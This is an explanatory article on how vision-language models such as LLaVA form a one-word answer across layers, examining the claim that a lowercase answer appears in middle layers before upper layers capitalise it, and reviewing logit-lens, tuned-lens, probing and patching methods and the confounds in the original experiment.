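# How vision-language models settle an answer in their middle layers and its written form in their upper layers

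## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to follow it?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an encoded image and text as input and writes text in reply. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM. When the input is a photograph and a short question, the reply is often a single word. The model computes that word through a few dozen layers in sequence, and researchers can inspect the intermediate result after each layer.

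Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined how an answer forms across the layers of LLaVA, a family of open models. Their first figure pairs a picture with the question "Are the blinds up or down?" The model prints "Up", but in its middle layers the most probable word is the lowercase "up".

Four researchers from Amsterdam, Copenhagen and Munich claim that a vision-language model has worked out its answer, in lowercase, by the middle layers, and that the upper layers then capitalize the first letter to produce the form the model prints. They call this pattern semantic generation followed by syntactic refinement, although the only "syntax" they tracked was the case of one letter. They posted the paper in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

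The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that "up" outscores "Up" at one depth and the order reverses at a greater depth. The stronger version is that the middle layers choose the answer and the upper layers only determine its written form. The reversal alone does not establish the stronger version, because a layer could do a lot of work that doesn't affect how two spellings of the same word rank.

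### From a picture to a word

LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in the study, is a good worked example because its design is simple. It consists of an image encoder, a small connector and a language model.

The image encoder is CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained to match pictures with captions. It takes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, which matches the count of 576 visual tokens per image in *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding some of those tokens to save computation. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In papers on this subject, "middle layers" and "upper layers" refer only to layers of the language model.

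The connector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which did this with a single matrix $W$: $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same length as the model's word vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5. In both versions, the language model receives each image patch as one more vector in its input sequence.

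Text takes fewer steps to turn into vectors. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a stored vector for each. The image vectors come first, then the question, then the label "Assistant:", after which the model writes its reply. When the question is as short as the one about the blinds, nearly all of the input is image patches. Two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues examined process the picture at a higher, variable resolution. *Script* reports 2,880 visual tokens for a 672 × 672 image in a setup of that kind.

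Now the stack. Three of the four models have 32 layers and the largest has 40. After every layer, the model holds one vector for each position in the input, the hidden state of that position. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, in two steps:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l-1)}$ is the hidden state that comes in from the layer below, $a^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $f^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors along the way.)

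Attention moves information between positions. For a given position it computes a weight for each position that it may draw on, and then adds up material from those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights come from

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two projections of the hidden states, $d$ is the length of a hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads, which run side by side. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The mask $M$ puts minus infinity wherever a position would otherwise draw on a later one, so that the weight there comes out as zero. Information therefore flows only forward. The question's positions can take in material from the image, but the image's positions, which come earlier, can take in nothing from the question.

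The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It takes the hidden state with the attention output already added, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions, so an experimenter who blocks attention from one group of positions to another cuts the direct path between them in that layer.

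### Why the last position

The model writes its reply one token at a time, and it predicts the first token from the final position of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5 the prompt ends with the string "ASSISTANT:", so that position holds a colon.

A colon looks like an odd place to search for the state of the blinds. But the mask allows the last position to draw on everything before it, and training has shaped the model so that the hidden state at each text position serves to predict the token that follows. At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by the unembedding matrix $E$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

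$$P_N = \text{softmax}\left(E\,h_N^{(L)}\right)$$

$N$ is the last position and $L$ is the last layer. The product $E\,h_N^{(L)}$ gives each token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A model that decodes greedily outputs the token with the highest probability.

The colon has another convenience. Its starting vector is the same whatever the picture and whatever the question. Unrolling the update formula gives

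$$h_N^{(L)} = h_N^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_N^{(l)} + f_N^{(l)}\right)$$

and the first term on the right is a constant. Whatever separates a picture with raised blinds from a picture with lowered ones must have come in through attention, in some layer or other, and a researcher can ask in which.

The sum also shows why we can speak of an answer "in the middle layers". The hidden state is a running total with the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can take the total after layer 20, say, and multiply it by $E$ as though the stack ended there. This method, called the logit lens, gives every token a score at that depth. "up" leads "Up" halfway through the stack in the sense that it scores higher in this calculation, although the model outputs nothing at that point.

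### One word, several tokens

A tokenizer usually stores "up" and "Up" as separate entries, even though a reader sees them as the same word. It often stores further entries for each with a space in front.

For example, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) list the entries for "yes" and "no" in LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, where they audit how researchers score the model's answers. POPE is a test in which a model must say whether a given object appears in a picture.

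| Written form | Entry without leading space | Entry with leading space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 3582 | 4874 |
| Yes | 8241 | 3869 |
| no | 1217 | 694 |
| No | 3782 | 1939 |

The numbers are arbitrary labels that don't show how the four versions of "yes" are related, so the model must learn any connection between them in training. Since the prompt ends in "ASSISTANT:", the reply counts as a word in mid-sentence, and the tokenizer includes the space before such a word in its token. On 9,000 test questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B began every reply with entry 3869 or entry 1939, the capitalised forms with a space.

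Each entry also gets its own score, and the lowercase and capitalised scores can favour different answers. On the hardest third of the test, the model answered "No" 1,644 times. In 924 of those cases, entry 3582 (lowercase "yes", no space) scored higher than entry 1217 (lowercase "no", no space). Jayakumar and Thilak recorded only which of the two scored higher, not by how much, and they ran a compressed version of the model, which limits how much one can conclude from the exact share. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the lowercase score is just a weaker version of the capitalised one.

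A tokenizer may also split a longer word into several tokens. A table in *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) shows a tokenizer that keeps " signature" and " Signature", each with its leading space, as single tokens, but splits them into "sign" + "ature" and "Sign" + "ature" when the space is missing. When an answer is split this way, its first token is only a fragment, which could also begin a different word.

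The surface form of an answer is its case, spacing and similar features, as opposed to its content. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) define a change of case alone as one in which the original and altered texts are identical once both are lowercased. They add that the two texts may still have different token sequences.

So the model has to choose a surface form as well as a meaning, and at the last position it chooses both in one step. For the blinds, there are at least four candidates, "up", "Up", "down" and "Down". Let $s(\cdot)$ be a token's score at some layer. Then $s(\text{up}) - s(\text{down})$ measures how far one meaning leads the other, and $s(\text{Up}) - s(\text{up})$ measures how far the capitalised form leads the plain one. The claim is that the first difference is clearly positive by the middle layers, while the second is negative there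 and turns positive only near the top.

The probabilities of all the candidates sum to one, so if the score of "Up" rises far enough, the probability of "up" falls towards zero even when its own score has not dropped. A falling probability for "up" therefore does not prove that the upper layers removed anything.

When only the meaning matters, researchers often add up the probabilities of a word's written forms. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), for instance, sums the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same two forms with a leading space, and treats the total as the probability of the word. Zhang and colleagues kept the capitalised and lowercase forms separate. Adding them would have hidden the shift from one to the other.

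Vocabularies conventionally have separate entries for "up" and "Up", but they don't have to. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) tests a scheme in which the tokenizer stores words in lowercase and puts one special token before title-case words and another before upper-case words. Under such a scheme, the reply "Up" would begin with the case marker, and the word itself would follow as a later token. The model would have to choose the capital before producing any part of the word, and a lowercase stage like the one in the LLaVA example could not appear in the same form.

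Whether the answer starts with a capital depends a lot on the format of the reply. When Liu and colleagues asked a partly trained LLaVA for the colour of a man's shirt, it replied with a full sentence that contained "yellow" in lowercase. When they added the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it gave the same colour as "Yellow", capitalised now that the word came first.

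### Why anyone cares

A capital letter is a small thing to study, but it is interesting because of what the ambitious version of the claim would imply about the rest of the network.

The claim, if true, would identify where the model decides on its answer. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "up", or to change that answer by altering hidden states, would need to work at or below the middle layers, because edits further up would come after the content of the answer was fixed.

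Suppose the blinds are down and the model prints "Up". Information from the relevant part of the picture may never have reached the last position. Or it may have arrived and put "down" in the lead, until a later layer overturned it. The two faults would need different repairs. If the upper layers only adjust the written form, the second should hardly ever occur, so looking for it is a good way to test the claim.

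The claim also matters for efficiency. The model processes every image token in every layer, so if the upper layers no longer use the image, an engineer could drop those tokens partway up and save computation. A riskier option is to skip some of the upper layers altogether. In the blinds example, the program would then print "up", which a person would mark as correct but a case-sensitive comparison with "Up" would mark as wrong.

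## How is an answer read from a layer before the last?

The logit lens is a way to read token scores from an intermediate hidden state. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in August 2020 in a post on the forum LessWrong titled "interpreting GPT: the logit lens". Zhang and colleagues cite the post as the inspiration for their own measurement.

The recipe has four steps, and none of them involves any training:

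1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and keep the hidden state at the last position after layer $l$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, the rescaling that it normally performs once, after the last layer.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix $E$.
4. Apply softmax.

In symbols:

$$P_N^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(E\,\text{Norm}(h_N^{(l)})\right)$$

*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for running the method on newer models, gives the formula in this form. Repeating the four steps for every layer produces a layerwise profile. The last layer serves as a check on the profile, because the formula there is the same as the model's own output step and must give the probability the model assigns.

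The profile of predictions across layers typically starts vague and ends sharp. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, with a twelve-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B. The obvious continuation, C, may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6, rise from there, and rank first only at the last layer. They add that on harder patterns the profile can stay flat until the last few layers.

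Taking one reading per layer is a convention. Wang's software takes readings at four points inside each layer, including one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. This helps show whether attention or the feed-forward network raised a token's score.

### The step missing from the formula

Zhang and colleagues print the formula without step 2, the normalisation, as $\text{softmax}(E\,h_N^{(l)})$. This is probably shorthand. They say they left layer normalisation out for conciseness, and they also omit it from their formula for the model's final output, where the model certainly performs it. Barez and colleagues also write the logit lens without it. But only the code behind the figures could confirm whether the published curves include the normalisation, which would change some readings more than others.

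The language models in the study belong to the Llama family or descend from it, and their final normalisation does two things. It divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size, and it multiplies each entry by a learned weight, the gain $g$:

$$\text{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

($d$ is the number of entries, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.)

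Leaving out the division multiplies every score in a layer by the same positive factor. This keeps the order of the tokens but can change their probabilities a lot. If "wood" scores 4 and "Wood" scores 1, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of "wood". Halving both scores makes the odds about 4.5 to 1, and doubling them makes the odds about 400 to 1. Hidden states tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to the total, so without the division the distribution would sharpen from layer to layer even if the ratios between the scores stayed the same. This could account for part of any rise in a probability curve.

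The gain weights some entries more than others, so it can change which token comes first. Leaving it out could therefore shift the layer at which "Wood" overtakes "wood", while the division has no effect on that layer.

### What softmax does to the numbers

Suppose the question is whether a fence is wood or metal, and the model prints "Wood". Take four candidates with invented scores: "wood" at 4, "Wood" at 1, "metal" at 2, and the whole rest of the vocabulary treated as a single candidate at 3. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

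$$P(\text{wood}) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^2 + e^3} = \frac{54.6}{84.8} \approx 64\%$$

"Wood" gets 3%, "metal" 9% and everything else 24%. Call this the middle layer.

In an upper layer, the score of "Wood" has risen from 1 to 9, while all other scores are unchanged, including the 4 for "wood". The probability of "Wood" is now 99%, and that of "wood" has fallen to 0.7%, only because the denominator grew. On a plot of the probabilities, the lowercase curve falls as the capitalised one rises, which can look as if the model is replacing one with the other.

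The table fills in the steps between the two layers, with "Wood" rising and all other scores fixed.

| Score of "Wood" | Probability of "wood" | Probability of "Wood" | Both together | Probability of "metal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 3% | 68% | 9% |
| 3 | 53% | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 24% | 64% | 88% | 3% |
| 7 | 5% | 93% | 98% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 99% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

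The effect of a two-point gain in score on probability depends on the starting score. A rise from 3 to 5 adds about 45 percentage points to the probability of "Wood", while a rise from 7 to 9 adds 6. Even if the score rises by exactly one point per layer, the probability follows an S-shaped curve with a steep middle, and a reader could easily mistake the steep part for the layers where the decision happens.

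The effect is stronger at the bottom of the curve, where a token competes with a large vocabulary. Suppose 32,000 tokens all start with a score of 0, and the answer's score rises by one point per layer. The answer's probability is 3% after seven layers, 41% after ten, and 93% after thirteen. A plot would show almost nothing for seven layers and then a sudden rise, although every layer added the same amount to the score. Real scores may not rise so evenly, but a jump in probability doesn't show whether the score also jumped, and Zhang and colleagues report probabilities.

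### Readings that hold up better

One remedy is to plot differences between scores in the same layer instead of probabilities, for example the score for "wood" minus the score for "metal", or minus the average score over the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every score in a layer leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 at layer 20 need not mean the same as a score of 4 at layer 35. Taking a difference cancels the constant. In the worked example, "wood" minus "metal" is 2 at both layers.

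Another option is to use ranks, which don't depend on the overall scale and so aren't affected by a missing division. In the upper layer of the example, "wood" ranks second in the entire vocabulary with a probability of only 0.7%. The rest of the vocabulary has a combined score of 3, so no single token in it can beat the score of 4 for "wood". A probability curve would show "wood" close to zero. However, ranks don't show margins, so a token in second place may be close behind the leader or far behind it.

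One can also pool the probabilities of the answer's written forms. If $A$ is the set of their tokens, the pooled probability at layer $l$ is

$$P^{(l)}(A) = \sum_{w \in A} P_N^{(l)}(w)$$

In the table this is the column "Both together". It rises smoothly from 68% to 99.7%.

Pooling loses information because the scores of a word's written forms do not simply rise and fall together. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained classifiers to recover details of the scene from the model's final scores. A classifier given only the scores of "Yes" and "No" identified the object's colour correctly 14% of the time, barely above the 12% expected by chance. With the scores of all written variants of the two words, some 10 to 13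 tokens, accuracy rose to between 29% and 41%, depending on the model. If every variant of "yes" had been a fixed offset from "Yes", the extra scores would have added nothing. It therefore makes sense to report the pooled curve alongside the separate ones, not instead of them.

Two numbers summarise a profile. The *onset layer* is the first layer at which the answer, in any surface form, passes a stated threshold, such as a pooled probability of 50% or a place among the top five tokens. The *crossover layer* is the layer at which the printed form overtakes the earlier one. In the table, the answer has already passed the 50% threshold in the first row, and the crossover comes just after the score of "Wood" reaches 4. The onset layer depends on the threshold and, if the threshold is a probability, on the scale of the scores, while the crossover layer depends on neither. A model that never shows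 a lowercase stage has no crossover layer, and it would be a mistake to report the first layer at which the capitalised form appears instead.

A crossover can occur between two different answers as well as between two spellings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which philosophy students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. One participant typed a list of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) and ended it with "pilot:". In several intermediate layers "steward" ranked high, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

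To separate a change of spelling from a change of content, a researcher also needs the score of the wrong answer's capitalised form. Suppose that "Metal" stands at −1 in the middle layer, so that "Wood" leads it by 2, just as "wood" leads "metal". If the upper layers only capitalise, adding 8 points to both capitalised forms, "Wood" ends at 9 and "Metal" at 7, which gives them about 87% and 12%. The original example ended at 99% because only "Wood" rose, and its lead over "Metal" grew from 2 to 10. In that case the upper layers would have changed more than the spelling, because they would also have made the model much surer of the content. Testing the stronger claim, that the upper layers only fix the written form, therefore requires tracking the lead of "Wood" over "Metal", not just the probability of "Wood".

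Researchers usually compare models of different depths by dividing the layer number by the total, since layer 20 is halfway up a 40-layer model but 62.5% of the way up a 32-layer one. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that a deeper model does the same things stretched over more layers. If capitalisation instead happens a fixed four layers before the end, the crossover falls at 87.5% of the depth in the 32-layer model and 90% in the 40-layer one, so the fractions would differ even though the mechanism is the same. Reporting the raw layer number, the total and the starting point of the count (some papers start at 0) lets readers compare layers either as fractions of the depth or by distance from the end.

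### The tuned lens

A more basic weakness of the logit lens is that the unembedding matrix was trained to fit hidden states from the last layer. A middle layer may hold the same information in other directions of the vector, and the matrix will then decode it wrongly or not at all. A low score for "wood" at layer 10 could mean that the model has not worked out the answer yet, or just that the matrix can't decode it at that depth.

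Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced a correction in 2023, the tuned lens. Each layer gets its own small translator, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, which converts the layer's hidden state into something closer to a last-layer state before the unembedding:

$$\tilde P_N^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(E\,(A_l h_N^{(l)} + b_l)\right)$$

To fit the translators, a researcher runs the model on a body of text while keeping its weights fixed. For each layer, an optimiser adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the early reading and the model's final output. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match exactly.

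In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the two lenses layer by layer on GPT-2 Small, a text-only model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Balogh measured how often each lens's top token was the correct next token across 204,800 tokens of encyclopaedia text.

| Layer (0 to 11) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
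| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The tuned lens's gain over the logit lens is largest at layer 6, in the middle of the network, where the logit lens finds little more than half of the correct predictions that the tuned lens finds. The gain is zero at the last layer, where there is nothing left to translate. Both lenses show slow progress in the lower layers and faster progress from about layer 7. In this model, then, the logit lens gets the trend right but understates how early the information is present. An onset layer from the logit lens is best treated as an upper bound, because the answer may well have been available in an earlier layer.

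Balogh also recorded the layer at which each correct token first ranked first under the tuned lens, which is an onset layer with "top rank" as the threshold. About 47% of the correct tokens ranked first at some layer, but only 39% did at the last layer, so roughly 8% reached the top rank and then lost it. Anyone who reports an onset layer should check whether the answer stays ranked first in later layers.

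These are results for one small model on one kind of text. They say nothing about pictures, or about upper and lower case.

The tuned lens can also mislead on the question of case. Its translators learn to match the final output, where the reply begins with a capital. If a researcher fits them on the opening words of replies, the vector $b_l$ alone could learn to raise the scores of all capitalised tokens at every layer. The lowercase stage would then disappear from the readings, although the hidden states had not changed. Fitting the lens on running text, where most words are lowercase, avoids this general bias towards capitals. If the lowercase stage still appeared there, one could be fairly confident that it isn't an artefact of a badly matched matrix. Barez and colleagues make the general point that a tuned lens can hide intermediate steps because it pulls its readings towards the final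 answer, and they cite evidence that it skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens, a newer alternative that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026, calculates its translator instead of fitting one to the final output. The translator is a matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's hidden state would alter the last layer's hidden states, averaged over many prompts and positions. The reading shows which words the current state tends to make more likely later on. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, the most informative readings came from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers came close to repeating the output.

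### Linear probes

All three lenses give their results as tokens. A linear probe does away with the vocabulary. The researcher chooses a property, say whether the blinds in a picture are up or down, collects hidden states from one layer for many pictures, labels each with the true answer, and trains a simple classifier on them:

$$\hat y = \text{softmax}(W h^{(l)} + b)$$

Testing the probe on pictures it was not trained on gives its accuracy at that layer, and repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. The probe can be accurate at a layer where neither "up" nor "down" ranks near the top, because training fits it to whatever direction in the hidden state separates the two cases.

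The logit lens is in fact a close relative. A token's score is the product of one row of $E$ with the (normalised) hidden state, so the difference between two scores is

$$s(\text{up}) - s(\text{down}) = (e_{\text{up}} - e_{\text{down}}) \cdot \text{Norm}(h)$$

which is a linear probe whose weights come ready-made from the model. A trained probe finds its own weights. That makes it more sensitive, and it also gives it more room to find things that don't matter.

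For that reason, Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on the same hidden states with random labels, then subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the second probe does nearly as well, the real probe's accuracy reflects its capacity to fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues also warn that low accuracy doesn't show the information is absent, since a linear probe cannot detect what the layer encodes nonlinearly.

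A probe that distinguishes "up" from "down" can provide evidence of when the answer's content becomes available, but it can't reveal a lowercase stage because it doesn't distinguish between spellings. Detecting the written form requires a separate probe, trained on prompts that call for the same answer in different written forms.

### Decodable does not mean used

A lens or a probe can show that a hidden state contains a piece of information, but that doesn't mean the later layers use it.

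Fedzechkina and colleagues asked their three models "Is there a … in the image? Reply in one word" about ordinary photographs, and looked at questions that had nothing to do with people. A linear probe on the hidden states of the best layer could tell whether the photograph contained a person with 93% to 94% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of probe got exactly 50% when it used only the final scores of "Yes" and "No", the two scores that mattered for the reply.

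The tuned lens did not filter it out either. Fedzechkina and colleagues tracked the scores of just those two words through all the layers, and a linear probe detected the person from these scores with 69% to 75% accuracy. So even the scores of the answer words alone contain information that plays no visible part in the answer.

The lowercase stage raises the same doubt. Suppose the logit lens ranks "wood" first at layer 20 and the model prints "Wood". The upper layers may have converted the lowercase word. Or "Wood" may have come from elsewhere, for example from information that attention brings in from the question, and "wood" may be a by-product with no further effect. Both explanations can produce identical logit-lens curves.

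To choose between them, one has to change the hidden state and watch the output, most commonly by activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues explain this method with two prompts, one about where the Eiffel Tower is, which leads a model to output "Paris", and one about where the Colosseum is, which leads it to output "Rome". The experimenter saves a hidden state from the first run, puts it in the corresponding place in the second, and lets the model finish. If the output switches from "Rome" to "Paris", that hidden state was enough to cause the change.

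In their worked example, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third in the hidden state they moved, but the patched model answered "Paris". The top-ranked token didn't match the model's answer, which is a good reason to be careful with "up" and "wood" as well.

Patching replaces the whole vector, so a successful patch at layer 20 would show that the answer depends on that state, without showing that it depends on the lowercase word in it. A finer method removes one direction $w$ and leaves the rest:

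$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Barez and colleagues describe this for directions found by a probe and call it amnesic probing. Here $w$ could be the direction that the logit lens uses for "wood". If removing $w$ stopped the model from printing "Wood", and removing an unrelated direction did not, the lowercase reading would seem to be a real step toward the answer. If the model still printed "Wood" without $w$, the result would be harder to interpret, because the hidden state may also hold the same information in another direction.

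Zhang and colleagues intervened on their models by blocking attention between groups of positions. This tests the route information takes to the last position, but it does not show whether the upper layers use the lowercase word once it is there.

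## What did the original experiment find?

The main result comes from LLaVA-1.5-13b, the largest of the four models, with 40 layers. Zhang and colleagues gave it roughly 5,500 questions about photographs, applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer, and recorded the probability of the correct answer with and without a capital first letter. They report the same pattern for two of the other three models, but the third, Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, has no lowercase stage.

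### The questions

All the questions come from GQA, a collection of 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions with a program. Each photograph has a scene graph, which lists the objects in it, their properties (such as colour and material) and the relations between them. The program picks an object from the graph, fills in a question template, and takes the answer from the graph.

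The reference answers are short and lowercase, for example "box", "cardboard" or "yes", so LLaVA's "Wood" counts as correct only if the comparison ignores case. Capitalizing an answer does not improve its score.

GQA sorts its questions into 15 groups by format (such as a choice between two options) and subject (such as an attribute of an object). Zhang and colleagues used questions from six of these groups. The last column below gives LLaVA-1.5-13b's accuracy on each whole group, before any selection.

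| Type | Example | Answer | Questions used | Accuracy on whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChooseAttr | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood | 1,000 | 90.17% |
| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed | 1,000 | 92.03% |
| ChooseRel | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right | 964 | 87.19% |
| CompareAttr | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color | 570 | 71.23% |
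| LogicalObj | Are there either women or men that are running? | No | 991 | 88.92% |
| QueryAttr | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left | 1,000 | 71.20% |

Zhang and colleagues explain in their supplement how they chose these six. They dropped four groups of plain yes/no questions ("Is the apple red?") as too simple. They then looked for groups with accuracy above 80% among the rest and found LogicalObj and four "choose" groups. They excluded the "choose" group about the scene as a whole because it had only 556 questions, although its accuracy was the highest of all (96.76%).

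Zhang and colleagues then added two types for variety. The model scored below 80% on QueryAttr and CompareAttr as whole groups, so they used only a subtype of each on which it scored above 80%: questions about position from QueryAttr, and questions about what two objects have in common from CompareAttr. The CompareAttr subtype supplied 570 questions, only slightly more than the group they had rejected as too small.

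Finally, they sampled up to 1,000 questions per type from those that LLaVA-1.5-13b had answered correctly. (The main text describes the criterion as questions that most of the models got right. For this model the difference hardly matters, because they also removed each model's own errors before the analysis.)

This procedure removed most of the open questions. The model scored 62.88% on questions like "What kind of fruit is on the table?" and 52.84% on questions like "What is the small girl wearing?", so neither group qualified. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, but each question in the final set allows only a few of them. Three of the question types name two options, and LogicalObj questions are answered yes or no. Questions about position probably have only a handful of answers, such as "left", "right", "top" and "bottom". CompareAttr questions may have only three, since Hudson and Manning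 linked pairs of objects in the scene graph when they shared a colour, a material or a shape.

### The curves

Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for all six question types. The probability of the lowercase answer rises sharply around the middle layers, from near zero to between 20% and 70% depending on the question type, then falls gradually to nearly zero. The probability of the capitalised answer stays low until after layer 20, then climbs.

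They conclude that the model "has already semantically inferred the answer by about halfway through layers", and that the higher layers then refine its syntactic correctness. (One of their conference slides swaps the labels of the two curves. The paper must have them the right way round, because the capitalised form is the one the model prints.)

The paper's text doesn't state the onset layer or the crossover layer. Its description suggests that the onset is around layer 20 and the crossover some way above it. The method description also doesn't specify whether "wood" means the vocabulary entry with or without a leading space.

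A peak of 70% supports the conclusion much better than a peak of 20%. At 20%, the answer might still rank first, if the other 80% is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, or it might be well behind a single competitor. Reporting the answer's rank would have distinguished the two cases.

When a question has only two plausible answers, the correct one can get a fairly high probability before the model has chosen between them. Suppose that after layer 20 the last position held the information that the answer is "wood" or "metal", but nothing from the picture. The logit lens could then give each word 50%. Averaged over a thousand such questions, the correct answer would also get 50%, which is well within the range that Zhang and colleagues report.

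For the three "choose" types, Zhang and colleagues also plotted a curve for the false option in each written form, which is the obvious check. But they give no values for these curves in the text and draw no conclusion from them.

The reported range for the correct answer limits how probable the false options can be. Probabilities add up to one, so in a type where "wood" and its counterparts average 70%, the false options can average at most 30% in the same layer, and the correct answer leads by at least 40 points on average. In a type where the correct answer averages only 20%, we can't tell from that figure whether it leads.

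If the lowercase false option stays close to zero while the lowercase answer rises, the middle layers already favour the right content. If the two rise together and separate only when the capitalised answer rises, the upper layers choose between them, and "refinement" would be the wrong word.

CompareAttr, LogicalObj and QueryAttr have no such comparison curve, because their questions don't name a false option. It would have been easy to add one for LogicalObj by tracking whichever of "yes" and "no" was the wrong answer to each question.

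Hudson and Manning trained a small network on the questions without the pictures, which gives a rough idea of how well a model can answer from the wording alone. It answered 62% of the logical questions correctly, 58% of the comparisons and 57% of the choices between two options, but only 23% of the open queries. For the formats with two possible answers, these scores are not far above guessing. The picture therefore matters for answering these questions correctly, but a middle-layer probability of around 50% does not prove that the model has used it.

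### Copying from the question

The question "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" contains the word "wood" in lowercase. Every question in the three "choose" types also contains its answer in lowercase, as does the question about the blinds. Attention can carry information from the position of "wood" in the question to the last position. If that information includes the token's identity, the logit lens may favour lowercase "wood" simply because it is spelled that way in the question.

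Zhang and colleagues do not raise this explanation for the lowercase curve. It is inferred from the wording of the questions and applies to more than half of them (2,964 of 5,525).

Some results in the supplement fit this. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the correct option, the probability of the printed answer fell in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat. In both question types, the options mattered far more than the rest of the question. Blocking the false option raised the probability of the correct answer. They explain that the question becomes easier without the false option. This implies that the last position normally receives something from the false option, "metal", that competes with the correct one, "wood".

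But these measurements concern the capitalised answer at the end of the network, so they don't show what happens to lowercase "wood" in the middle. Zhang and colleagues also place the flow from the options to the last position in the "higher layers", without giving layer numbers in the text. If that flow comes after the rise in lowercase "wood", it can't have caused the rise. They did not test this by blocking attention to "wood" in the question and then repeating the logit-lens reading in the middle layers.

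For ChooseRel questions, by contrast, blocking the correct option had no significant effect, although the lowercase stage appears there too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because of where the options appear. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" the options come before the end of the question, so their hidden states cannot contain information from the words that follow. The last position may get more from those later words, which can draw on the whole question.

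The other three types provide better evidence against copying. "No" does not occur in "Are there either women or men that are running?", "left" does not occur in "In which part of the image is the dog?", and "color" does not occur in the CompareAttr example. All three types still show the lowercase rise and fall, so copying can't explain the lowercase stage in general, though it may well make the rise higher in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat.

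In the "choose" question types, one can compare the right content with the wrong content, but the model may have copied the lowercase spelling from the question. The other types rule out copying, but they have no curve for the wrong answer, so the published curves don't show whether the model has chosen between the possible answers.

Even if the model copies the word from the question, the middle layers could still settle the content. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, Zhang and colleagues found that the later of two transfers of picture information goes mostly to the correct option rather than the false one. The position of "wood" in the question may therefore already encode that wood is the right material when the last position draws on it. The model would then have selected the answer before it was readable at the last position, and copying would explain only why the word first appears in lowercase.

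GQA has questions that would allow a cleaner comparison. One of Hudson and Manning's examples, "What is the large container made of?" (answer "cardboard"), asks about the same property as "wood or metal?" but does not include the answer in the question. Such questions belong to QueryAttr, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the position questions from that group. Comparing the two kinds of material question layer by layer would show how much the options in the question add to the lowercase rise.

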